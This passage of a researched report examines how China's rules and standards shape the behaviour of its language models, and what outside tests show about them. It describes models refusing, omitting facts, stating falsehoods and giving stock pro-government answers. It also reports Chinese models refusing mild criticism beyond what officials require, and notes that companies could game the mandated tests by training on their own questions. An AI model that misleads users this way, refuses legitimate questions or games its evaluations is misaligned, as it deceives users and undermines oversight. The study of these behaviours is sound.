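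Chinese models can pick up the official account from the web in the same way, but direct control appears to have a large additional effect. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o for 99 percent of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Pan and Xu found that the language of the question mattered less than whether the model came from China.

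Indirect influence can make a model's account of the Party more favorable, but it can't reliably stop the model from discussing the Tiananmen killings, because foreign websites still describe them. A government that wants to prevent such answers has to regulate the developer, filter the service or block it.

State text can also influence a model's answers without any training, through web search. Li and colleagues gave four models state-media articles to consult before answering questions about 251 disputed territories. The articles moved the answers towards the claims of the countries that published them, especially when the articles came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. Giving the models articles from all the rival claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but no more accurate when judged against Wikipedia. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama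 3.1, are old, and newer ones may weigh their sources better.

Researchers writing in Good Authority have no evidence that governments meant to influence language models, but they expect governments to try. A government that already runs a news agency could do this cheaply by publishing more free articles in languages with little other text online.

Developers have no easy remedy. Ahmed and colleagues recommend removing censored and state-written text from training data, but most copies of Chinese official text are on ordinary websites. Removing them also would not replace the missing criticism. For that, a developer would need more text from exiled writers, foreign reporters and others the censors cannot reach.

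## What China's rules require of model behaviour

China's rules require developers to train models to decline certain questions, a behaviour models don't learn from state-written text on the web. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that limits forbidden material in training data, also sets requirements for the model's answers. A companion standard covers the people who write and rate the examples used in post-training. Together, the two standards define much of what Chinese developers align their models to.

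### Answering and refusing

During training, a developer must treat safety as one of the main measures of an answer's quality. An answer is safe if it contains none of the 31 risks in the standard's appendix, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. According to CSET's translation of the standard, the developer can, for example, collect questions that provoke bad answers, use them to improve the model and test it again after every update. It can also fine-tune the model on "safety annotations", which are mostly risky questions paired with acceptable replies.

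At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a set of test questions must be free of all 31 risks. A note defines these answers as the model's original output, before any other processing. A company therefore can't meet the requirement by filtering the output of a badly behaved model. It can leave the remaining 10 percent to its filters and to the monitoring staff that the standard also requires.

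The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. The duty to answer counteracts the excessive caution that delegated censorship encourages, since a chatbot that refused to discuss politics at all would break the rule.

### The question banks

Each company writes three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The banks must cover every language the service supports and every type of content it produces, such as text or images.

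| Question bank | Minimum size | Required coverage | Smallest test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks: at least 50 questions on each of the 17 under socialist core values and discrimination, and 20 on each of the others | 1,000 questions marked by people and 1,000 marked by software | At least 90 percent of answers acceptable in each test |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks, at least 20 questions on each | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
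| Questions to answer | 500 | 13 subjects, at least 20 questions on each | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest permitted samples. Human markers accept 930 of its 1,000 answers, and the software accepts 915. The chatbot refuses 291 (97 percent) of the 300 questions it should refuse. But it refuses 21 (7 percent) of the 300 it should answer, and most of those 21 are about Chinese history. The chatbot fails because it has to meet every limit, and it could refuse at most 15 of the questions it should answer.

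The company retrains the model to be less cautious. The model now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it also answers 17 of the extreme ones. Its refusal rate on the extreme questions falls to 94.3 percent, so it fails again by two questions. To pass, it has to distinguish more accurately between questions such as what a Party congress does and how to overthrow the Party.

News reports have sometimes described these tests loosely. The general question bank covers privacy, trade secrets and bad medical advice as well as politics, but the headline of an article by Woo, *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, makes it sound entirely political. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that models should not reject more than 5 percent of the questions put to them, but in the standard that limit applies only to the bank of questions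 a model should answer.

The tests are also easier to pass than they look. The company writes the questions and marks the answers, and the standard doesn't prohibit training the model on the same questions. A model could therefore score well only because it had learned the test. Bit Wise pointed out that the May 2024 draft didn't require testers to try to trick the model by rephrasing forbidden questions, and the final assessment method doesn't require this either.

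### The people who write the examples

The companion standard, GB/T 45674-2025, also took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers annotation, which includes writing replies for a model to imitate and ranking replies to the same question. Developers can also train on the replies that annotators reject, to make similar ones less likely. The standard requires separate rules for safety annotation and for "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks.

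Annotators must pass a test before they start work, covering the relevant laws, the company's annotation rules and software, and the ability to recognise risky content. The person who labels an example may not also review it. If annotators disagree, an arbitrator decides and keeps a record. A supervisor also checks samples of everyone's work. When someone corrects an example, the company must record the original content, who wrote it and who changed it.

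Any developer might use such controls to improve its data, but on political questions they also leave annotators little room for their own opinions, because someone else reviews the answers and the records show who wrote them.

At least one reviewer must approve every safety example, and if more than 5 percent fail the check, the company must discard the batch. The rule is stricter for functional examples, which are used for an assistant's ordinary training. If a spot check finds any illegal or unhealthy content in them, the company must discard the whole batch. Ordinary training data therefore also has to be free of politically prohibited content.

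The standard recommends at least 200 safety examples for each main risk, or 6,200 for all 31. It also recommends that safety examples make up at least 3 percent of the annotated data, so 6,200 would be enough for a dataset of about 207,000 examples. According to Bit Wise, the draft had set the share at 30 percent. Lowering it was a large concession to developers, who can now spend almost all their annotation budget on making models more useful.

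None of the sample questions and answers in the standard is about a forbidden political subject. One user asks where to download pirated software, and the approved reply declines, cites copyright law and suggests free legal alternatives. Another asks how to build a perpetual motion machine, and the reply explains why physics rules it out. When a user asks for an introduction to Beijing, the approved reply is a cheerful tourist guide that lists Tiananmen among the landmarks, while the rejected reply advises the user to visit Nanjing instead.

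A company can learn the required tone from these examples, but not what to say about June 1989.

### How a service gets approved

Filing begins in the company's home province. Guangzhou's city government describes the procedure in an official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the internet regulator and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, which include a safety assessment report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its annotation rules, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also describes its algorithm, training data and content moderation.
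3. It carries out its own assessment and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again. Otherwise, the office forwards the application to the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing.
6. The national regulator reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A successful service gets a filing number. An unsuccessful company has to start again.

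The company must provide some test accounts with its added moderation and others without it, so officials can see how the model answers unfiltered. This is good evidence that the regulator cares about the model's trained behaviour and not just the finished product, although the guide doesn't specify how well the unfiltered version must perform.

A business that only builds an application on someone else's filed model follows a simpler procedure called registration. It doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report, and the local office makes the decision.

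The regulator does not publish its own test questions. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a *Financial Times* investigation from July 2024. People involved told the newspaper that officials asked each model large batches of questions, many of them about political sensitivities and Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special team carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, asked other firms for advice and passed the second time. The employee said the process took months and required "a bit of guessing and adjusting".

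Lawyers who had guided companies through filing gave a similar account in interviews between April and June 2024 for Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. They said a company might have to fine-tune its model several times before the regulator was satisfied. Some lawyers believed the regulator had outsourced its tests, and sources disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models or just passed on the documents. Guangzhou's guide assigns testing to the province, but practice may vary elsewhere.

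Scholars have disagreed about whether filing is in practice a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, writing about the early practice, cited lawyers who thought many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argued that officials treated filing as a licence, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Sheehan's description fits Guangzhou's procedure better, since a company there gets no filing number until two levels of government have approved its service.

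### Demands above the standard

Officials have reportedly asked companies for question banks at least ten times the minimum size in the published standard. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the regulator required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

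NetEase, which sells compliance services, gave lower figures. According to Bit Wise, NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general test questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. NetEase may have been describing what was enough in some provinces, while the *Journal*'s anonymous sources described the most demanding cases. Both accounts date from 2024, so the demands may have changed since. A small industry, including the specialised agencies in the headline of Woo's article, now helps companies meet them.

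Many services have completed filing despite the difficulty. China had 190 filed models in August 2024, according to Bit Wise, and 988 filed services by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), added 133 for September and October, bringing the total to 1,245. Foreign companies also file. A headline accompanying Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple had completed filing for its AI service on tablets and laptops.

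These totals don't show how many companies failed or gave up, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. Bit Wise was told that a company can't really fail, since it can adjust its model and try again, although some may be stuck in that cycle for a long time.

A company's duties continue after approval. If monitoring finds a problem, the company must fix it promptly and improve the model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It must also repeat its safety assessment after any important update and monitor what users ask. The *Journal* reported in 2024, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, that companies had to cut off anyone who asked three improper questions in a row or five in a day. The final standard still requires companies to act against persistent offenders but lets each company set the limit.

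### Forbidden outputs or positive doctrine

Article 4 of the Interim Measures covers both what a model should believe and promote and what it must never say. It begins with a duty to uphold the core socialist values, but the rest of the sentence lists what services must not generate.

The national standard defines this requirement almost entirely by what models must not say. Its section on socialist core values lists eight ways to violate them and doesn't describe an answer that upholds them. The 90 percent requirement also measures only the absence of risks. A model that described China's legislature in dry, neutral language, without praising anything, would pass.

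Three clauses come closer to doctrine:

- Section 5.2 of GB/T 45654 requires developers to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". On political subjects, an official could take the second phrase to mean the Party's view.
- Section 6 of GB/T 45674 requires safety rules that help annotators write "positively guiding" replies to risky questions. In the standard's own example, this means recommending legal software, but a company could apply the same method to a question about protest.
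- Appendix B of GB/T 45654 lists 13 subjects for the bank of questions that a model should answer. Nine are about China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs.

CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) describes the 2024 forerunner of the standard as including guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. That description would be too strong for the final standard, whose refusal test checks only whether the model answers such questions. A separate test checks whether answers contain any of the risks.

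However, the two tests together favour the official account. Suppose a user asks about a soldier whom the Party honours as a martyr, and historians doubt the official story. If the model refuses to answer, it loses a mark in one test. If it explains the historians' doubts, a marker in the other test might decide that the answer harms the national image. The model can safely repeat the official story or give a bland summary that omits the dispute.

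The written rules list forbidden outputs, and no clause orders developers to train their models on official accounts. But models have to answer questions on subjects where criticism is risky, so a developer who wants its model to pass testing reliably has a reason to train it on those accounts. The regulator's own tests might require more than the written rules do. The *Financial Times* reported that officials wanted to ensure that models "embody core socialist values", but it didn't publish any questions that a model could pass only by praising the Party.

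### Is this ordinary safety regulation?

Developers elsewhere also train models to refuse some requests, pay people to rate answers and measure how often a model refuses harmless questions. They would recognise most of the 31 risks too. One could reasonably conclude that China has written down common industry practice and added a few political items.

The objection is right about the methods, but the standard doesn't treat all the risks alike. The general question bank covers all 31, with more questions for some than for others. The keyword library and the bank of questions to refuse have to cover only the 17 risks under socialist core values and discrimination. The refusal bank must include questions about subversion, the national image and separatism, but a company could pass the refusal test without asking any about endangering someone's health, stealing personal data or revealing trade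 secrets.

But only three of those 17 risks are plainly political. The standard requires at least 20 questions for each risk, so those three account for 60 of the 340 questions it allocates, or 18 percent.

The refusal test limits a model's political answers more than the general test does. If a company wrote the minimum of 50 general questions for each of the three political risks, those 150 questions would be 7.5 percent of the test's 2,000. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all of them could still score about 92.5 percent and pass. In a refusal bank of 500, the 60 political questions would be 12 percent. A model that answered them all would refuse at best about 88 percent of the bank and fail.

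The *Journal*'s report suggests that officials make this test much more political in practice. If 150 of the 300 questions in a sample concerned ideology and criticism of the Party, a model that refused all the others could answer at most 15 of those 150 and still pass.

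## What tests of Chinese models show

The Cyberspace Administration keeps its test questions secret, but outsiders can write their own and put them to the models it approves. DeepSeek's models censored 2 percent of sensitive questions, 36 percent or nearly all of them, depending on the published study. The researchers asked different questions and counted different things as censorship.

A model can withhold the truth by refusing, omitting facts, stating falsehoods or arguing for the official position:

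| Behaviour | Example from a Chinese model | How researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology, with the explanation that an AI assistant can only provide objective information | Search for error messages and stock phrases |
| Omission | An account of Chinese internet controls that never mentions the Great Firewall | Check the answer for key facts, or compare it with the model's own reasoning |
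| Falsehood | The claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist | Compare the answer with known facts |
| Advocacy | A declaration that China and Taiwan will surely reunify, in reply to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement | Look for official phrases, or ask judges how far the answer favours the government |

A single reply can state a falsehood, hide facts and promote the government's account all at once. Calling the detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers" does all three, and a test that counts only refusals would not detect it.

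### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, testing most of them in 2023 and adding DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. Each of their 145 questions asked for basic information about a person, event, law or organisation, such as the journalist Gao Yu. They took the subjects from three sources: events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015.

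A model often answers the same question differently each time, so Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot). They classed a reply as a refusal if it was blank, or if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". They classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about Gao, for instance, had to mention a journalist whom the authorities had arrested.

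| Model, asked in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60 percent | 8 percent |
| DeepSeek | about 36 percent | about 22 percent |
| Ernie Bot | 32 percent | about 18 percent |
| ChatGLM | 10 percent | about 8 percent |
| American models | 0 to 2.8 percent | 6 to 10 percent (GPT models only) |

The gap in refusals is very large. The gap in accuracy comes from DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, since Baichuan and ChatGLM were not significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5. But Baichuan refused so often that it gave few answers that could be wrong. If its 8 percent inaccuracy rate is a share of all replies, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.

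Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about Wei Jingsheng, a campaigner for democracy, and got the reply that there was "no official information in China indicating that he is a democracy activist". This reply looks more like a result of political training than of ignorance.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, but this is weaker evidence. Once Pan and Xu removed the refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 400 characters, slightly longer than GPT-4's and clearly longer than Llama 2's. Much of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o, which gives long answers on all topics.

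Baichuan most often refused questions about democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues and local protests. It seldom refused questions about leaders, policies or historical events. The other Chinese models' refusals followed a similar pattern.

### What each comparison rules out

To test why Chinese models refuse more than American ones, Pan and Xu picked out 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often and came much closer to the American models. If they refused more because they were worse, or because their customers didn't want a chatbot for politics, they should have done badly on these questions too.

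This comparison can miss answers that repeat the official account. The government constantly discusses many of the 30 subjects, so a model can answer questions about them by repeating what it says. Xi Jinping, for example, counts as less sensitive because official biographies of him are widely available, and a flattering answer about him would count as normal.

Another possibility is that censored Chinese text taught the models what to avoid. If so, the same model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more in Chinese, but that this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The language of the training text alone therefore can't explain most of that gap. Chinese developers might still collect or filter their English text differently, which this comparison would not detect.

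The models' release dates are a third clue. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and its origin in academic research may also explain why it refused less.

Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. They compared products of different companies, which differ in their data, engineers and customers as well as the laws they must obey. Proof would require something closer to an experiment, such as comparing two versions of one model that differed only in whether the rules applied to them. Liu and colleagues make the same point about comparing models by country of origin. They found that the average gap in political refusals depended on which models they included, so they relied on varying the request within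 each model.

There is also documentary evidence that officials intervene. In its report on its 2025 campaign, the regulator described better blocking of political content and said that Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources", as Pan and Xu note. Together with the written rules, that report makes regulation easily the most plausible main cause of the refusals, though the experiment alone can't establish it.

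### Where the censorship happens

DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning, which makes it easier to tell a filter from trained behaviour. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, researchers took 646 subjects from an archive of censored Chinese articles and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. They also asked it to comment on 20 subjects unrelated to the Chinese government, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

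DeepSeek's interface blocked four of the 646 questions with the message "Content Exists Risk" and gave a blank response to eight more. On another 72 questions, or 11 percent, R1's reasoning mentioned the subject but its final answer contained none of the subject's keywords. None of this happened with the 20 comparison subjects.

The 2 percent figure counts only the 12 errors and blanks as refusals. An apology that never named the subject would have been among the 72. The questions were also milder than Pan and Xu's, since many were about public health, education or the economy, and few about famous dissidents.

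To look for subtler omissions, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, and asked it to write the answer that should have followed. R1's own answers often lacked words that V3 used, including "transparency" on 52 of the 286 subjects that concerned particular events. They used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which the researchers link to the vocabulary of the *People's Daily*. This is weak evidence of propaganda, because such words are also common in Chinese business reports and two models can have different styles. The 72 answers that dropped the subject altogether are more convincing.

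*R1dacted* showed that much of the censorship is in R1's published weights. The researchers gathered questions about sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that two OpenAI models or a Llama model flagged as unsafe. They kept the roughly 10,000 that R1 censored. R1 answered 97.3 percent of these with a stock statement in favour of China and refused only 2.7 percent. A test that looked for censorship by searching for apologies would have counted nearly all of these replies as answers.

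The researchers kept only censored questions in that collection, so it can't show how often R1 censors. To measure this, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90 percent of the questions on 20 others. The least censored subject was the Great Leap Forward, on which R1 censored two thirds of the questions.

Removing questions that any model might refuse was an important precaution. *R1dacted* found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of an older set of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, because many of them asked for something harmful. The security firm Promptfoo tested DeepSeek with 1,156 questions, apparently the same set (Washington Times, 2025). In April 2025, a US House committee said that "up to 85 percent" of DeepSeek's responses are altered or suppressed (Taipei Times,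 2025). Figures like these mean little unless other models are tested on the same questions.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict *R1dacted*. It measured how far several models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects departed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. R1's answers departed significantly, but those from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Neither copy's answers departed significantly on 100 questions about American politics.

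Amazon's copy may have behaved differently because of how Amazon runs it. R1 gives its stock statements mostly when it skips its reasoning, so a host that makes it reason first could remove most of them without changing the weights. But censorship can remain on an outside host. When *R1dacted* tested V3 on Microsoft's servers, V3 still censored 13 percent of the questions that R1 had censored.

V3 and R1 share a pre-trained model, so most of R1's stock statements must come from later training. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found the same trend with its own questions in Chinese. V3 gave complete answers to 52 percent of them in December 2024, while the original R1 did so for 30 percent. The May 2025 update of R1 gave even more stock answers.

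Training a model to censor takes few examples. *R1dacted* describes a small Qwen model trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning plus 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten added examples, the censorship rate was 98.5 percent when the examples were outright refusals and 82 percent when they were stock statements. A company that wants to pass a test quickly might therefore prefer refusals. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects that the examples had not covered, so some of a model's refusals may be unintended.

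DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's output, and they censored no more than 0.3 percent of the questions that R1 had censored. *Information Suppression* suggests that these smaller models were stricter than R1, but *R1dacted* found the opposite. If officials had insisted on censorship in every set of published weights, DeepSeek probably could not have released these models. Their release fits the Interim Measures, which regulate services and not the publication of models.

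Other developers may still have trouble removing the censorship. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that companies building on Chinese models struggled to remove their official guidance. Casademunt and colleagues cite an earlier study that found refusals in line with the Party's position even in versions of these models that others had tried to uncensor.

### Official narratives and the question of Taiwan

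Checking answers for official narratives can reveal advocacy that counting refusals misses, but someone has to decide what a good answer is. Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, set the standard for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided certain official Chinese phrases, so a neutral description of the dispute could fail.

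| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2 (China) | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat (China) | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max (China) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (China) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros agree with other tests of R1. Qwen3 Max repeated official Chinese claims about Taiwan. Alibaba's interface returned an error even on simple questions, such as the date of Taiwan's national day, which suggests a filter. But the French model scored lower than MiniMax, so a low score alone is not evidence of Chinese control.

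The data are too limited to support Ko's boldest claim, that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi scored worse in English because their developers deliberately aimed propaganda at foreigners. Only DeepSeek Chat showed a difference that Ko counted as statistically significant, and its Chinese and English results differed on just four questions. If neither language had an advantage, all four would still favour the same one 12.5 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁴). Ko also asked the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, which may have led the models towards Taiwanese sources.

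The US government has run larger tests through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and that the pattern appeared in both English and Chinese.

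CAISI is not neutral. Its announcement praised American AI at length and quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that reliance on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Its finding about DeepSeek is still credible because it is consistent with independent academic work. The fourfold figure is of limited use without the underlying rates, since a rise from 1 to 4 percent and a rise from 20 to 80 percent are both fourfold.

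In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points, roughly as many as those of the May 2025 version of R1. The figure was only 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September, so these scores cannot be compared with its earlier ones. Its 2026 evaluations of two stronger Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, covered capabilities and, for GLM-5.2, security and safeguards. They did not report a test of political narratives.

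Not every test has found such a gap between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and got almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The results may differ because Kimi's developer concentrated its political training on Chinese, while other companies covered more languages. *R1dacted* found an intermediate gap for R1, which censored over 99 percent of the test questions in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

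The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* found DeepSeek fairly neutral on Estonia's independence in 1991 but increasingly evasive and ideological on recent events. DeepSeek often refused to discuss a Chinese ambassador's 2023 remark that former Soviet republics lack effective status under international law. In another finding from Estonia, described by the Washington research institute CEPA, testers asked about the Russian atrocities in Bucha and DeepSeek added, without being asked about China, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". These examples show official Chinese positions appearing in answers about other countries, but not how often this happens.

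### Models from 2026

Recent tests suggest that some Chinese developers are replacing refusals with fluent answers that give the government's account. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. They showed the models 200 photographs on subjects such as Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Tibet and mostly asked for a plain description. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, separately judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. On a sample of 200 replies, their judgements matched those of most human experts 89 percent of the time.

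Over four generations, Alibaba's Qwen models refused less often but used the Chinese government's framing more often. Counting only refusals would therefore make Qwen appear to be getting freer.

The trend fits the national standard's limit on refusing questions about China. But the four Qwen models also differed in size and design, and all were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. Better models recognise more images, and Yang and colleagues found that official framing depended on recognition. The framing persisted when they reduced a politically famous photograph to a silhouette, and was most common, at 36.5 percent, when they named the subject without showing a picture. The slant therefore seems to come from what the models have learned about the subject, and a newer model may produce more of it partly because it has learned more.

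The larger models still refuse some requests. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless political claims and requests involving the kind of criticism of China found in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless requests and 18 percent of the critical ones. Compliance was 55 percentage points lower on the critical requests for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 points lower for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests.

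Kimi K3's result reflects both a filter and the model's own refusals. Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could reply. If the model would otherwise have complied with all 55, the filter accounts for about 28 of the 64 points and the model's refusals for the rest. Anyone running Kimi K3 on their own computers would avoid the filter but probably not the refusals.

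### Weighing direct and indirect influence

Pan and Xu counted refusals and found that a model's country of origin matters much more than the language of the question. Waight and colleagues compared the slant of answers and found that American models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese, which they attribute partly to state-controlled media in the training text. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things.

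State-controlled news can teach a model to praise the Party, but it seldom contains anything like a chatbot's refusal to answer. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese, even though OpenAI's models had memorised official Chinese phrases. It could have slanted every answer without affecting the refusal count. The accuracy measure would also miss most slant, since an answer can include the key facts and still present them in the government's favour.

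Counting refusals may also understate the effect of language on Chinese models. Liu and colleagues found that these models deflect requests in Chinese more often than they refuse them. Pan and Xu's study would not count a long, vague answer as a refusal, so it would leave out some of the extra evasion in Chinese.

Yang and colleagues measured refusal and slant in the same experiment, and for slant their results look quite different from Pan and Xu's. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing in every model, including the two made outside China. Chinese origin multiplied the odds by between 1.6 and 3.2, depending on the judge. The two effects appeared to be independent, which a simplified version of their model expresses as:

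log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*·origin + *c*·language

Here *p* is the probability that a reply uses official framing. Origin is 1 for a Chinese model and 0 otherwise, and language is 1 for a question in Chinese and 0 for one in English. Suppose that a foreign model uses official framing in 5 percent of its English replies, that Chinese origin doubles the odds and that a question in Chinese triples them. The starting figure is invented, but the multiples are in the range that Yang and colleagues found:

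| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model | 5 percent | 14 percent |
| Chinese model | 10 percent | 24 percent |

In this example, switching the language to Chinese changes the answers more than switching to a Chinese model does. Pan and Xu found the reverse for refusals, which depended much more on the model than on the language.

The effect of language on foreign models is good evidence of indirect influence, since Beijing doesn't regulate their developers. In Chinese models it is harder to interpret. A company that expects officials to test its model mainly in Chinese might do most of its political training in Chinese, which would widen the gap between languages even if web text had no effect. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that the training text explains much of it. Either political training or web text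 could explain why Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost four times as high in Chinese as in English.

Direct control, including companies' efforts to anticipate what officials want, explains nearly all of the refusals and R1's stock statements. Indirect influence better explains the slant in American models. Both affect Chinese models, but direct control probably has the larger effect on the most sensitive subjects, as the difference between V3 and R1 suggests. Direct control may matter less for ordinary political questions, because developers didn't need to train the model to give answers that were already common on the Chinese web.

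These tests can't show whether a refusal comes from an official's order or a company's caution. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused some mild criticism of a kind that censors often tolerate, even though they could distinguish criticism from organising when asked. At least some of these refusals probably go beyond what officials want.

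## Whether political control makes models less capable

A model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics may still be excellent at mathematics or programming. But in 2023, several writers expected censorship to hold back Chinese language models in much more than politics.

### The forecasts of 2023

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made the most detailed case that political control weakens models in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They wrote it for *Foreign Affairs* to persuade Americans that regulating AI would not hand the lead to China. They judged that Chinese language models were years behind, and Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. They blamed censorship, but also a shortage of advanced chips, dependence on foreign research and a weak economy.

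Their argument about censorship starts from the fact that users can raise any subject with a chatbot. Developers don't understand their models well enough to block one subject precisely. The available methods work "more like sledgehammers than scalpels", so a model trained to avoid forbidden answers also loses some useful ones. Developers everywhere face this trade-off, but Chinese companies have to be more cautious because a mistake can do them so much harm. The censorship also covers opinions on ordinary subjects, such as the health of the economy and the war in Ukraine. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine suggest 1989.

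Roach (2023), an economist at Yale, was more concerned about data. Roach wrote that information is the "raw fuel" of large language models and that censorship leaves China with "small language models". Toner, Xiao and Ding also expected compliance to be expensive, because the April 2023 draft rules would have made developers verify the truth of their training text.

This pessimism was common. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* says that when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, people who followed Chinese technology thought censorship was almost certain to hinder it. The pessimism continued after China softened the rules that July. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to "core values of socialism"* suggested at the time that the Chinese public might get weaker AI than the West and that China could lose the AI race.

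### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek, then little known, released R1 in January 2025. The breakthrough wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Other Chinese companies have since kept fairly close to the leaders. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

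In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the lag at about eight months. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied about two. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public, so developers could not have trained on them. The gap varied greatly between tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
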